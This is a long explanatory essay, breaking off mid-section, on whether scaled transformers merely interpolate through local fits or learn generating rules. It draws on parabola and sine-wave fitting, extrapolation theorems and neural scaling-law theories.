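# Does Scaling Transformers Work by Brute Force or by Learning Structure?

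## The argument and the main reply

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. They have improved largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text. Some researchers think a bigger model only makes more and finer local approximations of its subject, while others think it also learns the rules that generate its data.

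### Transformers, training and scale

Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other positions in the text, so the numbers for "bank" depend on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. Another step then transforms each list separately. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. These calculations depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one value affects another. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as having 48 layers and over 1.5 billion parameters, and as trained on more than 8 million documents. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion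 parameters.

Those parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the piece that actually comes next, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. It then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes a rule of grammar or arithmetic into the network. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code or proofs, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This stage accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, although most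 of what the models know still comes from the text.

Scaling means increasing the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation. As these increase, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, and a formula for that curve is called a scaling law. A lower loss shows that the network's predictions improved, but not how the network makes them.

To find that out, researchers look at the values inside the network while it runs. They can train a probe, a small separate program, to read some quantity off those values, such as whose turn it is in a game. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. So researchers also overwrite some internal values, or set them to zero, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

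### Interpolation, extrapolation and piecewise approximation

Suppose a driver knows that a car takes 18 metres to brake from 60 km/h, 32 metres from 80 km/h and 50 metres from 100 km/h. To estimate the distance from 70 km/h, the driver takes the halfway value, 25 metres. This is interpolation, predicting a new case from nearby known cases, and it works well here, since the true distance is 24.5 metres. None of the measurements is near 200 km/h. Extending the straight line through the last two gives 140 metres, but the car needs 200 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed (for this car, speed squared divided by 200). Predicting that distance correctly would be extrapolation, which means predicting correctly outside the range of the known cases.

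Joining the measurements with straight lines is a piecewise approximation, a set of simple local fits, none of which contains the overall rule. More measurements help a great deal inside the measured range but hardly help outside it. With an entry every 10 km/h instead of every 20, the largest error inside the range shrinks from half a metre to an eighth of a metre. But however dense the table is, extending the last line never gives more than 150 metres at 200 km/h. The structure here is the formula that generates the data, and a driver who knows it doesn't need the table.

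Some neural networks are literally piecewise approximations. Many networks contain units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and a simple layered network built from such units computes a surface of flat facets joined at creases. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a network of about 700 parameters on a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, and the network produced a faceted approximation of it. Transformers fit this description less closely. Attention multiplies together values computed from the text, which bends the facets, so "many local fits" is an analogy for transformers and needs separate evidence.

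### The case against scale

Dan Elton (2022), in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, applied the picture to transformers anyway. Elton, who worked on AI for medical imaging, wanted to explain why he worried less than others about a scaled-up GPT-3. John Wentworth (2025), in *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, came to a similar view from watching newer models fail at proofs. Put together, the argument runs like this:

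1. A transformer reduces its input to fewer dimensions, keeping the main ways in which the data vary.
2. In that smaller space it handles a new case by interpolating between nearby training cases, through many simple local fits.
3. A local fit holds only near the cases behind it, and no number of such fits adds up to the overall rule.
4. More parameters and more data bring more fits, and finer ones.
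5. Understanding a subject takes the overall rule, or at least one consistent picture of the whole.

It follows that scaling improves answers within the range of the training data and does not produce understanding.

Face recognition illustrates the first two premises. Hasson and colleagues describe a network that reduces a photograph from 145,200 numbers to 128, arranged so that pictures of the same person are close together. Recognising someone then means finding the nearest cluster. Elton thought transformers do something similar with language, and he compared the result to a nearest-neighbour method, which answers each new case by looking up the most similar old ones.

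Elton illustrated the third premise with a parabola, saying that a network would never find its formula however much data it got. Galileo observed that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not on the mass attached, a rule that also covers pendulums nobody has built yet. Elton doubted that a GPT model could read about pendulums, find such rules and apply them consistently. He cited GPT-3's score of 35% on school-level conceptual physics questions, where guessing gives 25%. That score is long out of date, but the premise doesn't depend on it. He accepted that small networks can arrive at an exact rule after long training, but expected this exception to stay rare.

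Wentworth's version of the argument is about consistency. He imagines a map of the world cut into small pictures and the original thrown away. A person would assemble the pictures into one map, but a language model, on this view, keeps them separate. It can chain three or four together to answer a question, but it would never look at the whole and hypothesise continental drift, or notice that the pieces cannot all fit. He had seen the same pattern in proofs, where a model defines a symbol one way and later uses it in an incompatible way.

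Wentworth wrote all this with his "LLM skeptic hat" on. He said that his impression that something is missing came before his explanations for it, and that he would still have it if they all turned out wrong. He also granted that larger models assemble larger consistent chunks, and called this a "pretty decent argument" that they end up working like human minds, "though the scaling rate seems pretty painful". He countered that people notice and fix an inconsistency without first growing a brain three times the size, but he was not very confident of that either. Commenters challenged him on it, and one pointed out that millions of people must have looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift. The concession about larger chunks seems more damaging than the drift example, because it weakens the third premise. If the pieces do join up as models grow, the remaining complaint is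 mostly about how much scaling that takes.

Jeremy Howard, who in 2018 helped establish the now standard method of training a language model on general text and then adapting it to a task, restated the argument in a March 2026 interview, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*. On whether models can extrapolate outside their training data, he said "no, they can't", but added that the data are so vast, and the ways of interpolating between them so many, that nobody yet knows the limits. He compared the models to a curve fitted to points, which veers off wildly where the points end.

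Howard's main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Anthropic had its model Claude write a C compiler in Rust, another programming language, without access to any compiler's source code. Howard called this interpolation between Rust programs and the many C compilers in the training data. He pointed to a design choice in the result that otherwise appears only in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers a mistake. This is good evidence that Claude copied that choice, but weaker evidence that it copied the rest of the program. Howard also reports that models suddenly become stupid when his research takes them beyond their training data. But nobody can inspect where that boundary lies, and unless someone can say beforehand which questions fall outside it, any failure will seem to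 confirm the theory.

Some researchers with related doubts have started companies. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion, the Transformer article reports. LeCun wants systems that predict an abstract summary of the world instead of individual words or pixels, while Silver wants systems that learn from their own trial and error instead of from human text. The founder whose view is closest to Elton's is Yuan Cao of the much smaller Unreasonable Labs, who calls a language model "a very, very dense net". He thinks more data and parameters make the mesh finer but always leave some small holes.

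### The reply

The main reply is that much of this is true, but that people start out the same way. Psychologists distinguish System 1, fast automatic processing, from System 2, slow explicit reasoning. People recognise faces, catch balls and speak grammatically through System 1, without being able to state the rules involved, and Hasson and colleagues argue that the brain acquires these skills by the same brute-force fitting as an artificial network. Explicit understanding comes later, when someone compares cases, notices a contradiction or works out a formula, and it builds only on the local fits already there. If this is right, human understanding also begins as a bag of map pieces, and the fifth premise no longer separates people from models, though the later stage might. The dispute is then whether models can reason their way from the pieces to the map, perhaps through a chain of thought,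 the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer.

### Three claims that need separating

People on both sides tend to treat the claims that models interpolate, that they lack concepts, and that scaling will stall as one claim, though each could be true without the others.

Whether models interpolate depends on the definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, counted a prediction as interpolation only if the new case falls inside the convex hull of the training data, roughly the region enclosed by a sheet stretched tight around all the points. That almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions, so practically every success of modern AI is extrapolation by this standard. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied by looking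 at the last layer before the output. Most test cases did fall inside the hull at that layer, and closeness to the training cases tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Elton and Howard also have closeness in mind, and it is the more useful definition.

Even on that definition, the claim that a transformer can only interpolate is false. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on rows of cells that are either on or off. A cell's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of cells are on among itself and its two neighbours. That gives eight possible patterns, and Gray withheld the answer to one. Flipping any single cell reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer, and Gray proved that standard methods based on similarity must get it wrong. Some of the transformers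 got it right. They had to predict several steps ahead, and a wrong answer for the missing pattern caused errors in later predictions that training did score. A probe could read the correct result only after the second layer, and setting that layer to zero destroyed the ability. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded with short training, but 47 of 60 did when Gray trained for longer on patterns that had failed at first. The result shows that a transformer can do more than interpolate, but not how often large models do so when they learn from ordinary text.

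Howard's own work is a counterexample to the idea that a model that interpolates must lack concepts. He built his 2018 system on the premise that good prediction requires them. To continue a sentence about a bill vetoed by the American president in 1956, a network needs to know who that was, which in turn requires some notion of presidents, leaders and groups of people. Freeborn also allows that a model can interpolate and have concepts. He argues that deep learning systems often understand parts of their subject, but in fragments that each work locally and seldom unite into a few general principles. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) is more pessimistic. It hypothesizes that ordinary training splits a function into redundant pieces and tangles them with pieces of other functions, so that behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other. In the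 study of language, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) accepts that earlier models often relied on heuristics, shortcuts that give the right answer for only some inputs, but argues that today's models do not rely purely on them.

The argument gives no reason to expect scaling to stall at any particular point. A cover of local fits can keep getting finer as long as there are enough data and computers, and with wider data, cases that once required extrapolation require only interpolation. Elton suspected in 2022 that a completely different design would soon overtake transformers. Four years later they still dominate, and the Transformer article finds "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working any time soon. Scaling could also stall for other reasons, such as a shortage of text or money, even for a model that had learned concepts.

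### Three questions for each case

Testing whether performance holds outside the training range requires a task where that range can be specified in advance, as it can for the speeds in the driver's table. Success well outside the range is hard to explain by local fits. Failure is more ambiguous, since a network may contain the rule and still misapply it to an input in an unfamiliar form.

Test scores alone can mislead about whether a model's internals compute a rule or a collection of local fits. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes Newton's formula, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Despite its lower score, only the formula captures how time and distance depend on each other. To tell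 such cases apart in real models, researchers write down the rival explanations and see which fits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for comparisons between quantities. It scores the correct rule and several shortcuts on how well each predicts a model's answers, and on whether interventions inside the model change the output as each would require. The shortcuts, some tied to the number and some to the unit, scored better than the correct rule.

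The table and the formula differ in how many more parameters and how much more data each gain in accuracy requires. For the driver, halving the gaps between the table's entries cuts the largest error to a quarter and takes about twice as many measurements. If braking distance also depended on the car's load and the wetness of the road, halving all the gaps would take about eight times as many. The formula takes only a few measurements to determine. A model has probably found the formula if its errors vanish at some fixed size, but it looks like the table if it has to grow many times over for each further small gain.

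## Fitting a parabola and a sine wave

The driver's braking table approximated a parabola with connected straight lines. A small neural network trained on y = x² does much the same. Elton took the parabola example from Hasson and colleagues, who also tested a network on a sine wave.

### How a ReLU network draws a parabola

Each unit in the network is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies its input by one parameter, adds another to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). The graph of its output is a flat line that bends into a sloping one at some point. With a single layer, the network's output is a weighted sum of these graphs. Straight lines add up to a straight line, so the sum can bend only where one of the graphs bends.

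Ten units are enough to follow y = x² quite closely between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 0.1·max(0, x) + 0.2·max(0, x − 0.1) + 0.2·max(0, x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·max(0, x − 0.9)

The first unit gives the line an initial slope of 0.1. The second unit switches on at x = 0.1 and raises the slope to 0.3. The slope rises to 0.5 at x = 0.2 and reaches 1.9 on the last piece. The line touches the parabola every 0.1 from 0 to 1 and runs slightly above it in between. The gap is widest in the middle of each piece, where it equals a quarter of the square of the piece's width. That is 0.0025 with 10 pieces and 0.000025 with 100.

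Beyond x = 1 no more units switch on, so the line continues at a slope of 1.9. At x = 10 it reaches 1 + 1.9 × 9 = 18.1, while the true value is 100. With 100 pieces the last slope is 1.99 and the line reaches 18.91. More pieces bring the last slope closer to 2 and the prediction closer to 19, which it never exceeds. Using ten times as many units therefore reduces the largest error inside the range by 99%, but reduces the error at x = 10 by only about 1%.

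Training would not place the bends this neatly, and real networks have several layers. A second layer bends the output of the first, which can give many more pieces for the same number of units. The number of pieces is still finite, so there is always a last one.

### Inside and outside the range of a sine wave

A sine wave is harder to fit than a parabola because it has several bends, but it should be easier to continue because its values stay between −1 and 1 and repeat. Hasson and colleagues used a network with one input, three layers of 300 units and one output, with about 180,600 adjustable weights. They trained it on 10,000 examples with x between −5 and 5, then tested it on 10,000 new values between −15 and 15. Its predictions matched the true curve inside the training range but did not continue the wave outside it. The sine formula, with a single adjustable parameter, would have been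 right everywhere.

They also trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It correctly continued waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, which they had left out of training, but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. This network did continue curves beyond the part it had seen, but only at frequencies within its training range.

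The range from −5 to 5 holds only about one and a half waves, so the data may not have been enough to determine how the curve continues beyond it. Hasson and colleagues used this doubt to defend the network. They retrained it on 30,000 points from −15 to 15, taken from a random walk, which follows no formula. The network fitted that curve well too, while a sine formula would have fitted it badly. They argue that in a messy world, wide and dense data are often more useful than a simple rule. That seems right for recognising faces, but in arguing this they accept most of the critics' description of how such networks work.

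The finite number of pieces guarantees only that a ReLU network becomes straight eventually, perhaps a long way out. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved this for ReLU networks of any depth. They also proved that networks of tanh units, which use a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a bend, level off to a constant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how soon the straightening happens. Take any direction v from the origin and go a distance t along it. For any further step h, as t grows,

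f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β·h

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the network's slope within ε of β, t has to be of the order of 1/ε, so going ten times as far shrinks the guaranteed gap to about a tenth.

The theorem holds for a two-layer ReLU network trained to minimise squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, which assumes infinite width, random starting parameters of a particular size, and infinitely small training steps. No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. Outside the training range, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these networks' predictions, which usually began to straighten close to the edge of the data. In that region, the networks failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots, but did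 well on linear functions if the training data covered every direction from the origin.

Elton's claim about the parabola is therefore too strong if it covers every neural network, because the result depends on the units. When Xu and colleagues used units that square their input, a two-layer network continued quadratics correctly, but a four-layer network did not, because squaring a square gives higher powers. Ziyin and colleagues built a unit that computes x + sin²(x), and their network continued a sine wave at the right frequency, though with a slightly wrong height. In both cases the designer had put the missing structure into the units. Even that may not be enough, since *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks with Ziyin's kind of unit often drove the frequency as high as it would go and missed the correct solution.

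### From small networks to transformers

None of these theorems covers a transformer, because attention multiplies functions of its input together. An attention step computes three linear functions of its input, called queries, keys and values. It multiplies queries by keys to get weights, and then multiplies the values by those weights. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) shows that if the weights pass through a ReLU, attention is a cubic spline, a surface made of cubic pieces, because the product of three linear functions is a cubic. Stacking layers raises the degree further. Standard transformers replace the ReLU with softmax, which turns the products into positive weights that add up to one and smooths away the creases between the pieces.

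So Elton's phrase "piece-wise linear interpolation" is wrong for transformers. With ReLU weights, a single attention step can compute the parabola exactly. If the query and the key both equal x and the value equals 1, the output is x². This fails with softmax, because weights that add up to one cannot grow with x. But fitting curved pieces can still be interpolation. Splines interpolate with curves, and a cubic that fits well between two points can be further off beyond them than a straight line would be. Lai and colleagues show that the pieces are curved, but whether training finds a rule that holds outside the range the pieces cover remains open.

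A second reason the parabola doesn't carry over directly is that language models receive numbers as text. The small networks receive x as a quantity, so x = 10 is ten times as far from the origin as x = 1. A language model looks up each symbol of "10" in a fixed table, which gives a list of numbers for that symbol. However large the number, no symbol's entry is far from the origin in the sense of Xu and colleagues' theorem. The model is instead seeing a new combination of digits.

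A transformer can still fail in much the same way. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one on y = sin(x) for x between −3π and 3π, with x written as a sequence of symbols. That range holds three complete waves, twice as many as in the earlier experiment, but the transformer could not continue the curve outside it.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues gave transformers two repeating sequences of digits with different periods. The model had to continue both sequences and add them digit by digit, dropping any carry. The training periods ranged from 4 to 14, but combinations with both periods between 8 and 11 were withheld. The transformer scored 94.7% on combinations it had trained on, 29.8% on the withheld combinations and 22.6% when either period fell outside the training range.

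They then tried the two remedies that scaling offers. First, they narrowed the range of periods, which packed the same number of examples more densely and shrank the gap. This raised the score on the withheld combinations to 56.5%, but the score outside the range hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.7%. Going from 3 layers to 7 raised the score on the withheld combinations to 57.2% and the score outside the range to 32.7%. These results roughly match what the case against scale predicts, with large gains in the gaps and small ones outside. The match isn't perfect, since the deeper model gained ten points outside the range, and 30% inside a gap is poor even for interpolation.

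Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that transformers cannot represent such repeated rules, but it covers only the part of the design that encodes the positions of symbols, and they acknowledge that it leaves out attention. The proof therefore cannot show that a whole transformer is unable to represent these rules, and Gray's transformers, which recovered a missing rule, make any such general claim doubtful. Liu and colleagues also trained fairly small models from scratch on one task and did not let them write out intermediate steps, which a person adding two long repeating sequences would certainly want to do.

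### Interpolation in many dimensions

With one input, it is easy to see whether a new x lies inside the training range, but a photograph or a paragraph has thousands of inputs. Balestriero and colleagues object that, with so many inputs, practically every new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Their argument starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose the training points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and the number roughly doubles with every two additional dimensions.

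Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and a trained network may pick out those ways. Balestriero and colleagues tested this possibility too, using a trained image network that summarises each picture in 512 numbers. They picked some of these numbers at random and counted how many test pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 of the numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

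Bonnasse-Gahot objects that this overlooks curvature. Villages along a winding coast road differ only in how far along it they are, yet a village halfway between two others rarely lies on the straight line joining them. To account for curvature, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the last layer of an image classifier from 128 numbers to a handful and then rebuild the layer from those. Four or eight numbers preserved the classifier's accuracy, and most test pictures lay inside the hull once compressed this way. The more accurate classifiers needed fewer numbers.

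Reducing the number of dimensions can also create interpolation that was absent in the original space. No corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but when Balestriero and colleagues flattened an eight-dimensional cube with eight standard methods, many corners ended up inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's check that accuracy survives the reduction gives some protection against this, but some cases remain uncertain.

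The classifiers were also small ones that sorted handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result may not hold for a large transformer.

Suppose language models do interpolate in a space they have learned. A commenter on *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* replied that "it's not clear that this limits them in any meaningful way", especially as the network also learns the mapping into that space. With the parabola, for example, if an early layer computes u = x², the target becomes the straight line y = u, and two training points fix it for every x. Interpolating in u then amounts to extrapolating in x, which is how the squaring units of Xu and colleagues succeeded.

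However, the network has to learn the mapping from the same data. If it builds u out of ReLU units fitted between 0 and 1, then u is wrong at x = 10, and fitting a straight line in u doesn't help. Interpolating in a learned space doesn't in itself prevent a network from extrapolating, but whether it extrapolates correctly depends on whether the mapping holds beyond the data.

In Gray's experiment, the similarity-based methods failed on the raw cells. Gray then gave them the transformer's internal values after its last layer, taken from successful runs. One of the methods, which combines many decision trees, scored between 94% and 100% on these values. The pattern had become easy to interpolate because the transformer had already computed the answer.

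### Language models that state the function

Large language models can also fit curves from examples in the prompt, with no further training. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew random curves from known families, showed models up to 49 points with x between 0 and 29, and asked for the value at another x. They compared the models with two other methods. The crudest copies the value of the nearest known point. The other, Gaussian-process regression, is a statistical method that was given the family each curve came from, which makes it close to the best possible. Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, did much better than copying and came close to the statistical method as the number of examples grew. But the curves had no simple formula, and the test points came from the same range as the examples, so the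 results show that language models interpolate well, which neither side disputes.

An earlier experiment tested more directly whether a model can learn rules. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 additional training on 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as x + 14 and x/3 rounded down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and each basic training example showed its output for one whole number between −99 and 98. No example included a definition. They then asked the model what each function computes, without letting it write out any reasoning. For most of the simple functions, it could write a correct Python definition and work backwards from an output to the input. In another test, they trained the model only on distances between "City 50337" and other cities, and it named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time.

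A table of local fits between −99 and 98 doesn't contain a definition such as "x + 14", which applies to every number. So the inference from the parabola to language models fails for these functions. But the model struggled with more complicated linear functions, and it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply two functions one after the other.

A less impressive explanation is that GPT-3.5 may have recognised functions it already knew. Its original training text must have contained many definitions like x + 14. Treutlein and colleagues tried rarer ones, such as x + 883, and the model still did well. It therefore probably had not memorised each function separately, but its original training had certainly included addition.

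Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what this kind of training changes inside a model. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and the function 3x + 2, among others. Training a small add-on to a single early layer was enough for the model to describe the function. The add-on shifted the layer's values in nearly the same direction whatever the text. They then trained a fixed shift directly and applied it only where the function's code name appeared, and the model could again describe the function. They hypothesize that the model already represents such functions internally, and that training finds a shift that activates the right one.

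This favours recognition over discovery, though not conclusively. The shift looked nothing like the difference between the code name and the function's ordinary name, and it varied from one training run to the next. Wang and colleagues also found that when they trained add-ons to every layer at once, the model could almost never describe the function. They suspect that it overfitted the training pairs. If so, training more parameters made the model less likely to find the rule.

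Gray also tested a model that knew no functions beforehand and so could not recognise one. This transformer had about 180,000 parameters, almost exactly as many as the sine network. It started from random values and learned to work out which two operations connected a set of whole numbers. There were seven operations, including AND, OR and XOR on binary digits, and so 49 ordered pairs. Gray withheld one pair at a time. The transformer had practised each operation in other pairs, so only the combination was new. It could often name the withheld pair in symbols and apply it to a new number, and it did better than the similarity-based methods. Its accuracy roughly halved when Gray removed the intermediate results from its training answers.

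## Scaling laws and the smooth fall in loss

The straight-line fit to the parabola also follows a scaling law. Ten times as many pieces cut the squared error by a factor of 10,000, so the squared error is proportional to N^(−4), where N is the number of pieces. This is a power law, which means the squared error shrinks by the same factor every time N doubles. The exponent here is 4, and a larger exponent means a steeper fall.

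Language models also follow a power law, but a very flat one. Early measurements at OpenAI put the exponent for parameters at about 0.076. At that rate, doubling a model's size cuts its loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. A model that learned only exact rules could produce the same curve, so the slow improvement doesn't rule out learned structure, even though it looks like brute force.

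### The exponent that local fits predict

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, worked out how loss should fall if a network only makes finer and finer local fits. A network with N parameters can fix its output at roughly N points. (A ReLU network can have many more pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust them all independently.) Spread those points evenly over data that vary in d independent directions, and each direction gets N^(1/d) of them. The spacing s between neighbours is then

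s ∝ N^(−1/d)

A grid of 1,000 points has 1,000 positions along a line but only 10 along each side of a cube. In 40 dimensions, a grid with just two positions per side needs more than a trillion points.

Between the points the network draws straight pieces, and as with the parabola, their error is proportional to the square of the spacing. Squaring that error gives the loss:

loss ∝ (s²)² = s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

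Language models train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gave to the correct next word. When errors are small, the amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value also grows with the square of the error, so the exponent is still 4/d.

The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, however many inputs the network has. Villages along a winding coast road have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although a map gives each of them two coordinates. At d = 1, doubling the number of parameters N cuts the loss 16-fold, as with the parabola. At d = 40, the exponent is 0.1, so doubling N cuts the loss by about 7%, and halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the parameters.

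To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan needed data whose dimension they could control. They built "teacher" networks with random parameters and 20 inputs, and varied the number of nonzero inputs from 2 to 19. Then they trained "student" networks of many sizes to copy a teacher's output, using unlimited fresh examples. They got the exponent from how the loss fell as the students grew. They estimated d from the values in each student's last hidden layer by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. Four divided by the exponent was very close to the measured d. When they replaced the squared error with other powers of the error, the exponent changed as the derivation predicts.

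A random teacher has no simple rule for a student to find, so local fitting is about the best the student can do. For functions with more structure, Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a minimum. In one experiment they added together the outputs of three teachers, each with its own three inputs. The data then varied in nine directions, which predicts that the loss will fall by about 27% per doubling. It fell by about 60%, roughly the rate predicted for three directions. The students had apparently split the problem into its three parts, which made scaling much more effective even though they still fitted each part locally.

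The formula fits language models only loosely. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, using a method that usually underestimates high dimensions. If d is 90, local fitting predicts that halving the loss takes about 6 million times as many parameters, while the observed exponent implies about 9,000 times as many. The loss therefore falls faster than predicted. This is consistent with the theory, since 4/d is a minimum, but it gives the theory little support because any steeper curve would also be consistent. Sharma and Kaplan didn't know whether the gap came from structure in language, the transformer's design or an oversimplification in their theory.

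### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive a power law without any local fits. They suppose that predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has one or lacks it. The k-th most used skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−α−1), models learn the skills in order of use, and each skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it comes up. A model with the first n skills then loses only on the cases that need the others:

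remaining loss ∝ (n+1)^(−α−1) + (n+2)^(−α−1) + … ≈ n^(−α)/α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the remaining loss is proportional to N^(−α).

With α = 1, for example, the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. A model that has learned the ten most common skills has about 5.8% of its original loss left, and one that has learned the first hundred has about 0.6%. The model learns each skill all at once, but the later skills are so rare that each one lowers the loss only slightly, and the loss curve looks smooth.

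Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles, whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each input has 100 random binary digits and a marker for the puzzle. The answer is whether the number of ones among three digits, set by the puzzle, is odd or even. As with Gray's rows of cells, the answers to similar inputs are a poor guide to the answer for a new one. As they used bigger networks or more data, the loss on a single puzzle stayed level and then dropped suddenly, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly. A smooth loss curve can therefore be the average of hundreds of sudden drops, each of which occurs when the network learns an exact rule.

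The results on ordinary text are messier. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest did not fit the curve. They also tracked the loss on individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model predicts. On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens draw on several skills. That may be right, but if a sudden drop indicates one skill and a gradual fall indicates many, it is hard to see what pattern would count against their theory. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sudden drops may be noise.

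They also tried to find the skills and count how often each is used. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose loss depended on the parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If group size reflects frequency of use, the sizes should fall with rank k as k^(−1.083). The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and they count this as agreement. The test is very weak, because the two exponents imply very different scaling. Halving the loss would take 18 times the parameters with an exponent of −1.24, but about 4,200 times with −1.083.

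### Why the curve cannot decide

Local fitting explains an exponent by a dimension, and the quantization model explains it by how quickly skills become rare. Each can match any exponent by adjusting one number:

| Exponent | Loss cut per doubling of N | Parameters needed to halve the loss | Dimension, if local fits | Frequency of skill k, if discrete skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 1.2 times | 1 | k^(−5) |
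| 0.4 | 24% | 5.7 times | 10 | k^(−1.4) |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times | 40 | k^(−1.1) |
| 0.083 (Pythia) | 6% | about 4,200 times | 48 | k^(−1.083) |

Researchers would need to measure the dimension or the frequencies independently to choose between the explanations, and they can't yet do either well enough for language models.

Even clear evidence that models learn discrete skills would not show that they learn rules, because Michaud and colleagues' definition of a quantum covers a single remembered fact as well as an algorithm. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) start from a similar list of increasingly rare patterns and prove that the number of examples a model needs to learn a pattern doesn't affect the exponent for data. A lookup table that stores each pattern at first sight would therefore improve at the same rate as a learner that needs a hundred examples to extract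 a rule. A model made of discrete skills could be an enormous collection of memorised answers, which is close to what Elton meant by brute force.

Sudden drops in loss may not be a reliable sign of skills either. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from a more general model of data, of which the quantization model is one limiting case. In this theory, networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel instead of one after another, so skills could be separate even if none arrived abruptly.

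### A parabola that scales too slowly

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, found that the 4/d formula can fail even on the parabola. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 50 units on y = x² for x between −2 and 2, taking the median loss over 1,000 runs of each size. With one input, the formula predicts an exponent of 4, so doubling the network should cut the loss 16-fold. Networks of ReLU-type units started at that rate but soon slowed to an exponent of about 1, at which doubling the network only about halves the loss. Networks of SiLU units, a smoothed version of the ReLU, had an exponent of about 1 throughout.

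To find out why, they looked at SiLU networks with only two units. In the most accurate ones, the units formed a mirror-image pair, with nearly equal parameters except that one multiplied x by about 0.83 and the other by about −0.83. The sum of such a pair is the same for x and −x, as it is for a parabola, so the error contains no odd powers of x. The remaining parameters can then match the x² term exactly, leaving the x⁴ term as the main source of error.

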